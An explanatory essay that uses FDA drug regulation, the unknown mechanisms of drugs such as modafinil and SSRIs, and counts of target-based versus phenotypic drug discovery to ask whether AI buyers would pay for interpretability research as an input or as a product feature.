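# What drug markets show about whether AI customers will pay for understanding

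## What a drug's mechanism is, and why it is compared with AI

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of biological events by which it produces its effect, from binding to a molecule through to the change in the patient. Regulators approve some drugs, and patients take them, even though nobody can describe the whole chain. Writers on artificial intelligence often mention this because developers can likewise measure what an AI model does far better than they can explain how it does it. Some people conclude that if patients and health systems pay for effective drugs without asking how they work, AI companies' customers will presumably pay for performance too, and few will pay for research into how models work internally.

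Modafinil is a drug that keeps people awake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and doctors prescribe it for the sleepiness that comes with narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work. Teva's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the 2018 edition of the drug's US label, states under "Mechanism of Action", "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." The evidence that the drug works comes from trials. For narcolepsy, a later edition of the label, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), describes two nine-week studies in which 558 patients received either modafinil or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

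The sale of a drug whose mechanism is "unknown" shows at least that regulators can approve a product, doctors can prescribe it and patients can take it without an explanation of how it works. Whether it shows anything more about demand for understanding depends on what "unknown" means here, which is less than one would think.

### "Unknown" is a matter of degree

Right after saying that it doesn't know how modafinil works, Teva gives several paragraphs of pharmacology. In laboratory tests, modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that carries the signalling chemical dopamine back into nerve cells, and blocks it. The drug did not increase wakefulness in mice engineered to lack the transporter, which is strong evidence that the transporter matters, at least in mice. But in rats, haloperidol, which blocks the receptors that dopamine acts on, cancels amphetamine's waking effect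 but not modafinil's. That is odd if modafinil works simply by leaving more dopamine outside nerve cells. In cats, modafinil activated more limited regions of the brain than a dose of amphetamine that produced the same wakefulness, and nobody knows what that finding means for humans.

Much is known about the drug, but not enough to explain how it works. The label text that the FDA approved in 2004 had one more word, stating that the *precise* mechanism was unknown, which was arguably the better wording.

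It helps to separate four things one might know about a drug:

1. The target: which molecule in the body, usually a protein, does the drug act on?
2. The pathway: what happens next, in the cells and organs that the target belongs to?
3. The effect on the disease: why does that change make the patient better?
4. The differences between patients: why does one person respond, or react badly, when another does not?

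Researchers have a good candidate for modafinil's target, but they know only parts of the pathway and little about the effect. There is also a large gap in what they know about differences between patients. Modafinil can cause rare, life-threatening rashes, and Teva reports no known factor that predicts who will get one or how severe it will be. Doctors therefore have to stop the drug at the first sign of any rash, unless the rash clearly has another cause.

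The antidepressants called SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors) show the same pattern more clearly. It is well established that they block the reuptake of serotonin, another signalling chemical, into nerve cells. Pink Sheet's *AI And The 'Black Box' Problem* reports that an FDA official brought them up at a meeting on AI in drug development. "We have no clue," she said, about how blocking reuptake relieves depression or anxiety, which is probably the first thing a patient would ask. Her wider point was that understanding "is not 0/1", because people who work with a model typically understand some things about it and not others.

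Researchers don't have to learn these things in the order listed. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes a column for *Chemistry World*, gives the example of ezetimibe, a drug that lowers cholesterol by reducing how much the gut absorbs. When it won approval, its maker Schering-Plough knew roughly where it acted and what it achieved, but could only suggest that its target was some transport protein in the gut wall. This was nearly the reverse of the situation with SSRIs, where researchers know the target but can't explain the benefit.

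This weakens the commercial inference somewhat. Doctors do not prescribe drugs about which nothing is known. The examples show that partial understanding is enough for a sale when the trial results are good, and how much understanding is enough varies a lot from drug to drug.

### How a drug reaches a patient, and who pays

A drug programme usually begins in one of two ways. In target-based discovery, which Lowe says has dominated research for about the past thirty years, scientists choose a target and then search for a compound that acts on it. In phenotypic discovery, they choose compounds by their effect on cells, tissues or animals, and may learn the target much later or never.

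Either way, promising compounds go through safety tests in animals and then trials in people. Phase I trials give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy ones, to find out which doses are safe. Phase II trials look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and are usually the most expensive part of development. The developer then submits its evidence to the regulator, which judges whether the drug is safe and effective but does not require a known mechanism. Lowe remarks that every programme is partly phenotypic in the end, since even a developer with a well-defined target has to give the compound to people and see what happens.

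Different people make the decisions along the way, and different people pay.

| Step | Who decides | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | The developer | The developer and its investors; public funders for much of the underlying biology |
| Phases I to III | The developer and its investors, at each phase; the regulator can stop a trial | The developer and its investors, or a larger company that buys in |
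| Approval | The regulator | The developer, through fees, and the taxpayer |
| Coverage | The insurer or health service | The insurer or health service |
| Prescription and use | The doctor and the patient | The insurer, with the patient paying a share |

The FDA's role in this is limited. At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's hearing *Oversight of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2024), Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, compared the agency to a referee who applies a rulebook written by Congress. He also reminded the committee that doctors have the right to prescribe drugs "off label", meaning for uses the FDA has not approved.

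Timing is the part of the table that matters most for the question of demand. An investor who funds a compound before Phase II has no proof that it works in patients, so an account of why it should work is one of the few things to go on. A doctor who prescribes it after Phase III has the results. The investor may well care a great deal about mechanism and the doctor rather little. The modafinil argument draws a conclusion about the whole market but is based only on the bottom rows of the table, where performance data are plentiful. People could still pay for knowledge of mechanism at the earlier stages, even if no patient ever asked about it.

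### The counterparts in AI

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are what the developer wants. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the calculation it produces. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining these internal computations. Typically, a researcher records the activity inside the network while it handles some input, looks for patterns that go with a particular concept or step of reasoning, and then alters or removes such a pattern to see whether the output changes. The experiments on mice without a dopamine transporter used the same logic, removing one part to see whether the effect disappeared. Interpretability is thus the counterpart of studies of a drug's mechanism, and its results can also be partial. For example, a researcher may find the pattern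 that tracks a concept without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

Behavioural evaluation means testing a model by its outputs, without examining its internals. Testers may score its answers to exam questions or programming tasks, count how often attempts to provoke harmful responses succeed, or compare how people do their work with and without the model. This corresponds to the clinical trial and has the same main weakness, which is that a good result may not hold outside the conditions of the test. Modafinil beat placebo in adults with narcolepsy. But in a six-week study of 165 children and adolescents with narcolepsy, Teva reports, it showed no statistically significant advantage on a laboratory measure of sleepiness or on the clinicians' rating. Only 42 of them took the placebo, so the study may have missed a modest effect. Nobody could have predicted this result from the adult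 trials alone, but someone who understood the mechanism well enough might have.

Medical writers use the word "explainability" more often than "interpretability". They often mean something narrower by it, namely a reason the software supplies for one output, such as a highlighted patch on an X-ray. The two concepts overlap, but an explanation of this kind can look convincing without matching what the model computed.

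### Who has drawn the comparison

People have used the comparison both to excuse opaque AI and to warn against it. The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, used it to defend medical systems that are accurate but cannot explain themselves. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, used it to argue that hospitals should trust thorough validation over explanations of individual decisions. The law scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019) and *Intellectual Debt* (2022), used the same facts about drugs to warn that society builds up "intellectual debt" whenever it relies on answers it cannot explain. The debate over medical AI continues. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*,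 revisit the criticisms of explanation methods and argue that these methods are needed.

Califf's version carries the most official weight. At the House Committee hearing in April 2024, Representative Stephen Lynch asked him about AI in medical devices and raised several worries, including the lack of explainability of some diagnostic algorithms. Califf answered that he did not think explainability was "really the issue". He said drivers follow their car's navigation system and take it for granted because it works. He added that doctors know a lot about aspirin, including that it works for particular diseases, but are not so sure exactly how it works for each one. Pink Sheet's *The Aspirin Test For AI?* summarized this as the message that regulators need not know how medical AI works but must make very sure that it does.

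The second half of Califf's answer gets less attention than his aspirin example. Califf, who had spent five years at Google's parent company Alphabet between two spells at the FDA, said that AI which nobody monitors after installation "can go wrong in really bad ways". He said health systems would have to check constantly whether an algorithm's predictions were still accurate, and they were not yet set up to do so. In his view, we can do without an explanation only if somebody keeps measuring the algorithm's performance.

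Tala Fakhouri, a colleague of his who worked on AI policy at the FDA's drug centre, told the meeting on drug development that not all models are explainable. She said the agency puts more weight on knowing what data went into a model and why the developer chose a particular technique, Pink Sheet reports. Hussein Ezzeldin, another colleague, from the FDA's centre for biological products, said that a model nobody understands would be "a hard pill to swallow" if it were the only evidence, but that it would have some sort of validation if its output agreed with data the agency already had. On this view, understanding matters more when there is less other evidence, and one would expect the same to be true for the investor before Phase II.

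These remarks all concern what a regulator will permit, not what anyone will pay for. A regulator can accept an opaque product even if buyers would pay more for a transparent one, and the reverse is also possible. Using the FDA's tolerance or modafinil's sales to forecast what AI customers will do requires a further step, and people tend to confuse two different claims when they take it.

### Input and feature

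One claim is about understanding as an input, which a developer pays for because it makes the product better or safer, or makes it cheaper to prove that the product works. The other is about understanding as a feature, which a customer pays extra for, beyond what they would pay for the product's observed performance.

Suppose two drugs have the same trial results and side effects, but scientists know the mechanism of only one. If buyers will pay more for that one, they value understanding as a feature of the product. If they won't, the price won't reflect what its developer spent on working out the mechanism. Even heavy spending may still have been the right decision, because that research may be how the developer found a good drug before its money ran out.

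Modafinil's sales are only weak evidence about understanding as a feature, because its buyers never had the choice of an otherwise identical drug with a full explanation attached. They are hardly any evidence about understanding as an input, and the drug's label suggests that understanding is valuable in that role. Teva reports three trials of modafinil in children and adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, all of which showed a statistically significant benefit over placebo. Among the 933 patients who took the drug in that programme, there were three cases of serious rash, one of them possibly Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a life-threatening skin reaction. Modafinil is not approved for the disorder. A way to tell in advance which children would react might well have been worth a lot to the manufacturer, even if no parent cared about the biology.

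Companies also keep looking for a drug's mechanism after approval. Lowe points out that acting on a marketed drug's target is already known to work in human patients, and that identifying the target may lead to new research. That reason belongs with inputs. He adds that the details could help a sales force distinguish the drug from its competitors. That sounds more like a feature, though a sales pitch can work without buyers paying more.

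The same division applies to AI. A developer that looks inside its model to find out why it gives wrong answers, and then repairs it, is buying understanding as an input. A bank is buying it as a feature if it pays more for a model with well-explained internals when a cheaper rival scores just as well on every test the bank can run. Some cases fall between the two. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, on a talk by Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends using AI explanations to audit and monitor systems to catch their flaws and biases. A hospital that paid for such an audit would be a customer paying for understanding, but its aim would be fewer errors, so it would be closer to the developer than to the bank.

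## What drug regulators ask about mechanism

The law is more precise than the opinions of Califf and his colleagues about what a US regulator can accept. In *Public Law 87-781* (1962), the US Congress required drug companies to prove with "substantial evidence" that their products work. It defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. The definition is still in force in section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medicines.

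The definition includes nothing about how the drug produces its effect. A company could pass without explaining its drug's biology, and even an excellent explanation would not make up for the lack of a good trial.

The FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), explains that trials need controls because a patient may improve when the disease eases on its own or through a placebo effect, or may only seem to improve because the observer is biased. A control group, random assignment and blinding deal with all of these possibilities, and they are just as effective when nobody understands how the drug works. This is a large part of why medicine can manage without understanding mechanisms.

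### What the label has to include

Modafinil's label includes the sentence about its unknown mechanism because FDA rules require it. A 2006 rule requires the label of a newer prescription drug to have a "Mechanism of Action" subsection, in which the manufacturer summarizes what is known about how the drug acts in humans, at levels from the receptor to the whole body. If the mechanism is unknown, the manufacturer must say so. Older drugs come under a separate rule with much the same requirement, listed in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations as *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug products*.

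The FDA allows companies to sell a drug whose mechanism is unknown, but it requires them to tell doctors that it is unknown. People who quote modafinil's label as evidence that regulators are indifferent to mechanism are therefore slightly wrong.

The agency also thinks doctors can use the information. In *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016), it lists mechanism among the things to consider when choosing a treatment. It asks companies to cover the mechanisms behind serious side effects and to describe how selectively a drug hits its target if the data suggest selectivity affects safety or benefit. If a drug works in different ways in different diseases, the label should summarize the mechanism for each approved use.

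Under the same guidance, companies should leave out speculative claims about untested mechanisms and unsupported suggestions that a mechanism gives their drug an advantage. A company that has worked out how its drug acts can describe this on the label, but it can't suggest there that patients do better as a result without evidence. Sales figures might therefore understate what buyers would pay for a known mechanism. The effect is probably small, since most buyers presumably care about mechanism because they hope for better results, and a company with better results can show them.

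The EU's rules are similar. Under the European Commission's guideline, companies should describe the mechanism of action "if known" in the summary of product characteristics, the EU counterpart of the US label. This wording appears to let a company say nothing when the mechanism is unknown, whereas the FDA would require the company to state that it is unknown. EU regulators can refuse a medicine if the applicant hasn't adequately shown that it works, but not solely because its mechanism is unknown.

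The legal texts discussed so far support the argument from modafinil. The FDA's standards for trial evidence support it less well, because how much evidence the agency wants depends partly on what the company knows about the drug's mechanism.

### How mechanism reduces the evidence a company needs

In the past, the FDA usually expected two adequate and well-controlled trials. In 1997 Congress amended section 505(d) to let the FDA treat one such trial plus "confirmatory evidence" as substantial evidence if it decides, "based on relevant science", that the two together are enough. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence, so companies look to the FDA's guidance for what counts.

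In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance on what counts as substantial evidence that a drug works. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft as making a single trial the new default, perhaps to the point where the FDA would have to justify asking for a second. The firm also points out that many drugs had already won approval on one trial and that the statute has not changed. The guidance is not binding even when final, and the FDA was taking comments on the draft until 22 September 2026, so details may still change.

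The confirmatory evidence that the FDA considers strong comes mostly from trials of the same drug for another use or of other drugs in its class. Suppose a company has proved that its drug helps patients whose cancer has resisted other treatments, and now wants approval for newly diagnosed patients. One new trial may be enough, with the earlier ones as support. Whether the earlier trials count depends on how closely they match the new one in disease biology, the drug's mechanism, and the outcomes measured. A company can also point to trials of other approved drugs in the same class. The FDA then looks at how closely the new drug's mechanism matches theirs, how consistent the effects have been across the class, and how many approved drugs the class contains.

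Knowledge of mechanism gives the company a reason to treat a trial of something else as relevant, but it doesn't replace a trial here. A company with the tenth drug to block a well-studied enzyme can cite the trials of the other nine, while a company whose drug works in some unknown way has no such trials to cite.

The older trials often belong to a competitor. Without permission to use their data, the maker of a conventional drug may have to file a different type of application, which can require patent certifications and cause delay. The maker of a biological product, such as an antibody, generally needs permission unless it is applying to sell a copy. Arnold & Porter list the boundary between public science and another company's data among the draft's open questions. Some of the benefit of a shared mechanism may therefore go to whoever ran the earlier trials.

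The same reasoning can sometimes remove the need for a new controlled trial. The FDA may approve a drug for children based on trials in adults if there is scientific evidence that the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment are similar enough in both groups. Modafinil is a reason to be careful with this. It helped adults with narcolepsy, but the small study in children did not confirm that benefit, and a company that had assumed similarity would not have known there was any doubt.

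Companies may also offer mechanistic evidence in its own right, from laboratory work or from a clinical study that measures what the drug does in the body. The FDA discusses this under the heading of "regulatory flexibility", which it reserves for certain critical settings. It weighs how severe and how rare the disease is, and whether patients have another adequate treatment. Its conditions are demanding:

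- Scientists must understand the biology of the disease well.
- They must clearly understand the drug's mechanism.
- The company must show that the drug acts directly on a major driver of the disease.

The agency's example is a disease caused by a single faulty gene or enzyme and treated with a drug that corrects the fault or its consequences.

SSRIs would not meet these conditions, because researchers know their target but not why they help patients. Besides the target, the FDA wants to know the pathway and why the change makes the patient better. This caution is reasonable, because doctors have relied on plausible mechanisms before and been wrong, including with drugs that improved a surrogate endpoint without helping patients.

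A company that understands its drug poorly can still win approval on one trial if that trial is highly persuasive. The FDA would expect the trial to enrol broadly across several sites, measure an outcome that clearly matters to patients (such as death or irreversible harm), show supportive results on other outcomes, and have very little missing data. It also gives a warning about statistics that lets us roughly estimate the cost of not knowing the mechanism.

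### What a poorly understood mechanism costs

Companies usually test a drug at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, which means that a drug with no effect would have a 2.5% chance of producing a positive trial by luck. The share of positive trials that are wrong also depends on how many of the drugs that enter trials work, so it can be very different from 2.5%. If hardly any do, most of the positive results could be flukes.

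The FDA warns that the usual significance level may not limit false positives enough when a drug had a low probability of working before the trial. The agency says this probability might be low, for example, because scientists do not understand the disease and the drug's mechanism well. In such cases it may expect a stricter threshold.

The agency gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. In this example, 1,000 drugs each go through one trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works (90% power). If only 10% of the drugs work, 90 of the 100 good ones will pass, along with 2.5% of the 900 useless ones, which is 22 or 23 drugs. About 20% of the positive results are then false. If half of the drugs work, there are 450 true positives and 12 or 13 false ones, so the false share drops to 2.7%.

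In general, where *p* is the prior probability that a drug works and *α* is the significance level:

false share of positive trials = *α*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*α*(1 − *p*) + power × *p*]

For the poorly understood drugs to reach 2.7% as well, the significance level would have to be nine times smaller, or about 0.0028. This is because the odds that a drug is useless are nine to one with a prior of 10%, but even with a prior of 50%. Keeping the power at 90% would then take about 56% more patients. The number needed is proportional to the square of the sum of two values from the normal distribution, one for the significance level and one for the power. That square rises from (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 10.5, at the usual level to (2.77 + 1.28)², or about 16.4, at the stricter one.

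| Prior probability that the drug works | Test | Patients (usual trial = 100) | Chance that a working drug passes | False share of positive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One trial at 0.025 | 100 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 10% | One trial at 0.025 | 100 | 90% | 20% |
| 10% | One trial at 0.0028 | 156 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 10% | Two trials at 0.025, both positive | 200 | 81% | 0.7% |

The last row shows the traditional pair of trials, which gives more protection than the single strict trial but needs more patients and wrongly rejects more good drugs. The FDA notes that if the two trials have different designs, a flaw in one is less likely to spoil both. The arithmetic doesn't include this benefit.

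The cost of enrolling more patients can be estimated from the cost of pivotal trials, the ones a company relies on for approval. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018 that the median pivotal trial for drugs approved in 2015 and 2016 cost about $19 million, and that half of the trials cost between roughly $12 million and $33 million. If costs rise in proportion to the number of patients, enrolling 56% more would add about $11 million to the cost of the median trial, and between $7 million and $19 million across that middle range. It would add nearly $170 million to the cost of a $300 million trial.

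These are rough numbers. Some costs of a trial are fixed, which makes the estimate too high. But it also leaves out the extra months of recruitment, when the company has nothing to sell and its patent is getting closer to expiring.

The FDA says that a trial large enough to prove that a drug works may still be too small or too short to show that it is safe. If a company has to enrol thousands of patients to look for side effects, it gains little from being allowed a smaller test of effectiveness.

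The calculation also assumes that understanding a mechanism raises the prior from 10% to 50%, which is a big jump. Studies of drug pipelines could test whether anything like it happens in practice. A smaller increase would still help. With a prior of 30%, about 6% of positive trials would be false at the usual threshold, so going from 10% to 30% already removes most of the problem.

Failed trials are probably a bigger expense than the stricter threshold. With a prior of 10%, the imaginary companies run about 11 trials for every working drug they find, which costs about $210 million at $19 million a trial. With a prior of 50%, they run just over two, which costs about $42 million. If understanding does raise the prior, most of its value to a developer comes from avoiding failed trials. In all of this, understanding is an input to drug development.

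### When there are too few patients for a trial

Some diseases are so rare that no company could enrol enough patients for a normal trial. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a severe form of CPS1 deficiency, an inherited disease in which the liver cannot properly clear the ammonia that the body makes when it breaks down protein. The ammonia can damage the brain, and many affected babies die. In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave him the first dose of a gene-editing treatment that they and their collaborators had designed to correct his particular mutation. Over the following weeks, he could eat more protein and needed less of the medicine that keeps ammonia down.

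This treatment was made for one child, so a randomised trial was impossible. The doctors did have an unusually complete account of why it should work. They knew which gene was faulty, what the fault did to the liver, and which change to the DNA would repair it.

Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, who then headed the FDA's centre for biological products and the FDA itself, drew on the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025, when they proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway". In February 2026 the agency followed with draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It deals mainly with gene editing and with treatments based on RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, in cases where only a few patients can supply evidence. Arnold & Porter summarize what a company needs under the 2025 proposal, and the draft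 guidance keeps the same five elements:

1. The biology of the disease is well characterized. In the draft guidance this means a specific abnormality, such as a genetic variant, at the root of the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality.
3. There is good information on the disease's natural history, meaning what happens to patients without the treatment.
4. There is evidence that the treatment hit its target, for example that the intended edit took place.
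5. Patients' outcomes, or the course of their disease, improve.

In another advisory, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), the firm notes that the FDA and its officials have left open the possibility of applying the framework to other kinds of therapy, including those for common diseases.

The practical gain for a company is large. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, explains that the FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence for approval. Normally a company would run early trials before a pivotal one. This first study could be small, and it could compare patients with their own condition before treatment, provided that researchers can reasonably describe how the disease develops in untreated patients.

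The FDA maintains none of this changes the legal standard, and on paper that is right. A company still needs at least one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence. The law firm McDermott stresses in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that this applies even when the study is the first in humans. AGG, another firm, writes in *New Frontier* that companies must also show either a meaningful improvement in how patients feel, function or survive, or an effect on an accepted surrogate endpoint.

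The FDA has long accepted historical controls, so a study can count as well controlled even when everybody in it gets the treatment. In some diseases these controls are convincing. If untreated children with a certain mutation always get worse, and several treated children get better, chance and wishful thinking are poor explanations. A known mechanism gives another reason to credit the treatment with the change.

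This kind of understanding can also be reused. AGG report that the FDA discusses studying closely related genetic variants together in one development programme, where the science justifies it. If a company has shown that its editing method works for one mutation in a gene, it has presumably learned a good deal about the next. That could matter a lot commercially, because a treatment for a single child is unlikely to repay the cost of its own development programme.

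According to Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, patient groups worry that the framework's criteria are too narrow. They want treatments that slow a disease to qualify, not only those with dramatic effects. The request is understandable, but the lack of a control group matters most for these treatments. A declining child's recovery is strong evidence that a treatment worked, while a child who declines a little more slowly than expected might just have a milder case.

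The natural-history criterion has drawn criticism too. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology (ISPE), whose members study the effects of drugs in large populations, suggested in its comments on the draft that the FDA ask for "contemporary" data. ISPE (2026) also urged the FDA to consider good data from outside the United States. Both suggestions make sense, because old records may come from a time when general care was worse, which would make a new treatment look better than it is. For a very rare disease, one country may not have enough patients to show how the disease progresses.

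Ropes & Gray raises probably the most serious doubt, which is whether the FDA will act on its own guidance. Over the previous year, the agency had turned down several gene therapies and other rare-disease treatments supported by this sort of evidence and asked for conventional randomised trials. The firm also says it is unclear which common diseases could qualify. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said the framework could apply to any disease that meets the criteria. But companies can usually find enough patients with a common disease for a randomised trial, so there is much less reason to do without one.

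The framework was still provisional in June 2026. Comments on the draft guidance had closed on 27 April, and the FDA still listed it as not for implementation. By then Prasad and Makary had both left the posts they held when they proposed the framework.

The FDA's strictest requirements about mechanism apply to treatments for exposure to things like nerve agents and radiation. Researchers can't ethically poison volunteers to test an antidote, so the Animal Rule lets the agency accept animal studies as substantial evidence of effectiveness. The first condition in its *Animal Rule Summary* is a reasonably good understanding of how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents or reduces it. The effect must normally also appear in more than one species. A drug as poorly understood as modafinil would be unlikely to qualify. The FDA requires a known mechanism for these treatments because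 it can't rely on human trials of effectiveness, which usually allow a drug to be approved without one.

Regulators thus treat evidence of mechanism as a partial substitute for trial data. It helps companies that can easily enrol thousands of patients least, and companies that can't run an ordinary trial most. Even then, the company has to show that the treatment worked in at least one person or, failing that, in animals.

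## Approved drugs with unknown mechanisms: how many, and what followed when the mechanism was found

US law lets companies sell drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. People usually quote two figures for the share of approved drugs this describes, 7% and 18%. In a 2000 review, Jürgen Drews reported that 7% of approved drugs had no defined target. In a 2006 review, John Overington and colleagues could name the protein responsible for the effect of only about 82% of FDA-approved drugs, which leaves about 18%.

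Both figures are probably too high as estimates of how many drugs have no known target. Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, started with the 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, a public database that listed no primary target for 127 of them. They set aside 49 of the 127, mostly topical treatments, diagnostic agents and drugs that don't act through a protein. A program then compared the chemical structures of the remaining 78 with those of compounds known to bind to one or more of some 2,500 targets. A drug that resembles a target's known binders much more closely than chance would predict may well bind that target too. The researchers then searched the literature for earlier evidence of the predicted binding.

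Most of the missing targets were already known but had not been recorded in the databases. After this search, and an update to DrugBank that came out before the researchers submitted their paper, only 13 drugs, or about 1%, still had no sensible target. In a second database, of 1,431 drugs approved around the world, the number fell from 352 to about 40.

In some of the remaining cases, a drug's "known" target was wrong or didn't explain why the drug worked. Pharmacologists knew that cloperastine, a cough medicine, blocks histamine receptors, but this explains why it makes people sleepy, not why they stop coughing. The team found that it also binds another receptor, sigma-1, which earlier research had linked to cough. Benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, had no substantial effect on its accepted targets in the laboratory and bound to others instead. Presumably some other drugs that count as understood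 are also credited with the wrong targets.

### The share depends on the question

More recent counts differ because they use different criteria. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, sorted new drugs approved between 2013 and 2023 by mechanism. They classed the mechanism as "unclear" for 49 of the FDA's 583 approvals (8%) and 12 of the European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s 424 (3%).

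Of the FDA's 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms, 32 are among the 185 drugs that only the FDA approved. A drug can be missing from the EMA's list because its maker didn't apply there, applied later or went through a national regulator. So the gap between 8% and 3% is weak evidence that Europe turns down unexplained drugs. The FDA may still be more willing to accept incompletely understood drugs, as Lau and Seifert suggest.

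*A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) links 1,578 of 1,669 drugs to a molecule in the body or in an infecting organism. The other 91 are about 5% of the total, though some of them may not act on a biological molecule at all. The links come from drug labels, or from research papers if a label was ambiguous. If the papers conflicted, the researchers chose the most plausible account.

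*Systematically Prioritizing Candidates in Genome-Based Drug Repurposing* used a strict criterion. It selected drugs with exactly one target of known mechanism, because such drugs are easier to match with new diseases. Only 823 of 2,219 approved drugs met it.

| What a drug needs in order to count as understood | Drugs examined | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible target somewhere in the literature (Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues) | Approved drugs in DrugBank | About 1% |
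| A target that curators can assign from the label or the literature (Santos and colleagues) | 1,669 drugs, nearly all FDA-approved | About 5% |
| A mechanism that reviewers don't class as unclear (Lau and Seifert) | 583 FDA approvals, 2013–2023 | 8% |
| An identified protein responsible for the effect (Overington and colleagues) | FDA-approved drugs in 2006 | 18% |
| Exactly one target of known mechanism (*Systematically Prioritizing Candidates*) | 2,219 approved drugs | 63% |

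The 63% is not the share of drugs whose mechanisms are unknown, because a drug with two well-understood targets also fails that test. *How Reliable Are Ligand-Centric Methods for Target Fishing?* reports a median of three known targets per approved drug and an average of eight, and it is hard to work out which of them matter.

Researchers have many candidate targets for dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the FDA approved in 2009, but they disagree about which ones help the patient. The drug's label gives its mechanism as "unknown". Santos and colleagues compared the targets that others had recorded. One team listed a potassium channel and two adrenergic receptors, another listed only a different potassium channel, and DrugBank listed 18 proteins, all marked as having an unknown role. None of the three lists included the channel that recent experiments suggested was responsible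 for the drug slowing the heart.

These counts don't measure whether anyone can explain why hitting the target helps patients, or why only some patients respond. Most of the counts in the table would class SSRIs as understood, although researchers can't explain how they relieve depression. Incomplete explanations are probably very common, even though few drugs lack a plausible target. The drug market is therefore a poor guide to how buyers would treat a product nobody knew anything about.

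### How companies found their drugs

Other researchers have counted drugs by how they were discovered. If most of the important new drugs came from people who had no target in mind, that would suggest understanding isn't worth much even as an input to drug discovery.

The best-known count, published by David Swinney and Jason Anthony in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2011, covers first-in-class drugs, the first to work in a new way, that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Among small molecules (conventional chemical drugs, not biological products such as antibodies), 28 came from phenotypic discovery and 17 from target-based discovery. A Project Syndicate commentary calls this "highly significant", given how strongly the industry favoured targets at the time.

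The commentary argues that target-based programmes went wrong because they relied on too little understanding. It doesn't conclude that companies should stop trying to understand biology. A company that knows which protein is involved in a disease may still not know what a drug has to do to that protein. On this view, phenotypic discovery did better because it tested drugs in living cells and animals, which contain the complexity that the chemists had left out.

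In 2014 Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis published a different result in the same journal. They studied 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 and traced 78 of them to target-based discovery. Technology Networks reports that target-based small molecules made up 40% of first-in-class approvals in those years and target-based biological products 29%, for a total of 69%.

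Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. The comparison of 28 with 17 leaves out biological products, which are mostly target-based because a company normally has to choose a target before it can make an antibody against it. Phenotypic drugs make up 37% of all the first-in-class drugs in Swinney and Anthony's count, the figure that Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues quote. Eder's team also counted five more years of approvals. Drugs often take more than a decade to develop, so many of those approved by 2008 began when target-based methods were new.

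The teams also used "phenotypic" differently. Eder and his colleagues found 33 drugs whose discoverers had no target in mind, but they credited only eight to phenotypic screening, by which they meant testing many compounds for an effect without a target. Chemists found the other 25 by modifying compounds whose effects were already known. The 33 is the better figure for judging how often companies succeeded without a target.

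A later count looks much worse for target-based discovery. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that only 9.4% of small-molecule drugs came from target-based assays. But the count includes all approved drugs, many of them from decades when nobody could have run such an assay, so it is much better evidence of where today's medicines came from than of what a company should do now.

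A more serious limitation of all these studies is that they include only approved drugs. If companies had started ten target-based programmes for every phenotypic one, 17 target-based successes against 28 phenotypic ones would be a very poor result for target-based discovery. If they had started equal numbers of each, the difference would be modest. Telling these cases apart requires data on failures, which only studies that follow whole pipelines include.

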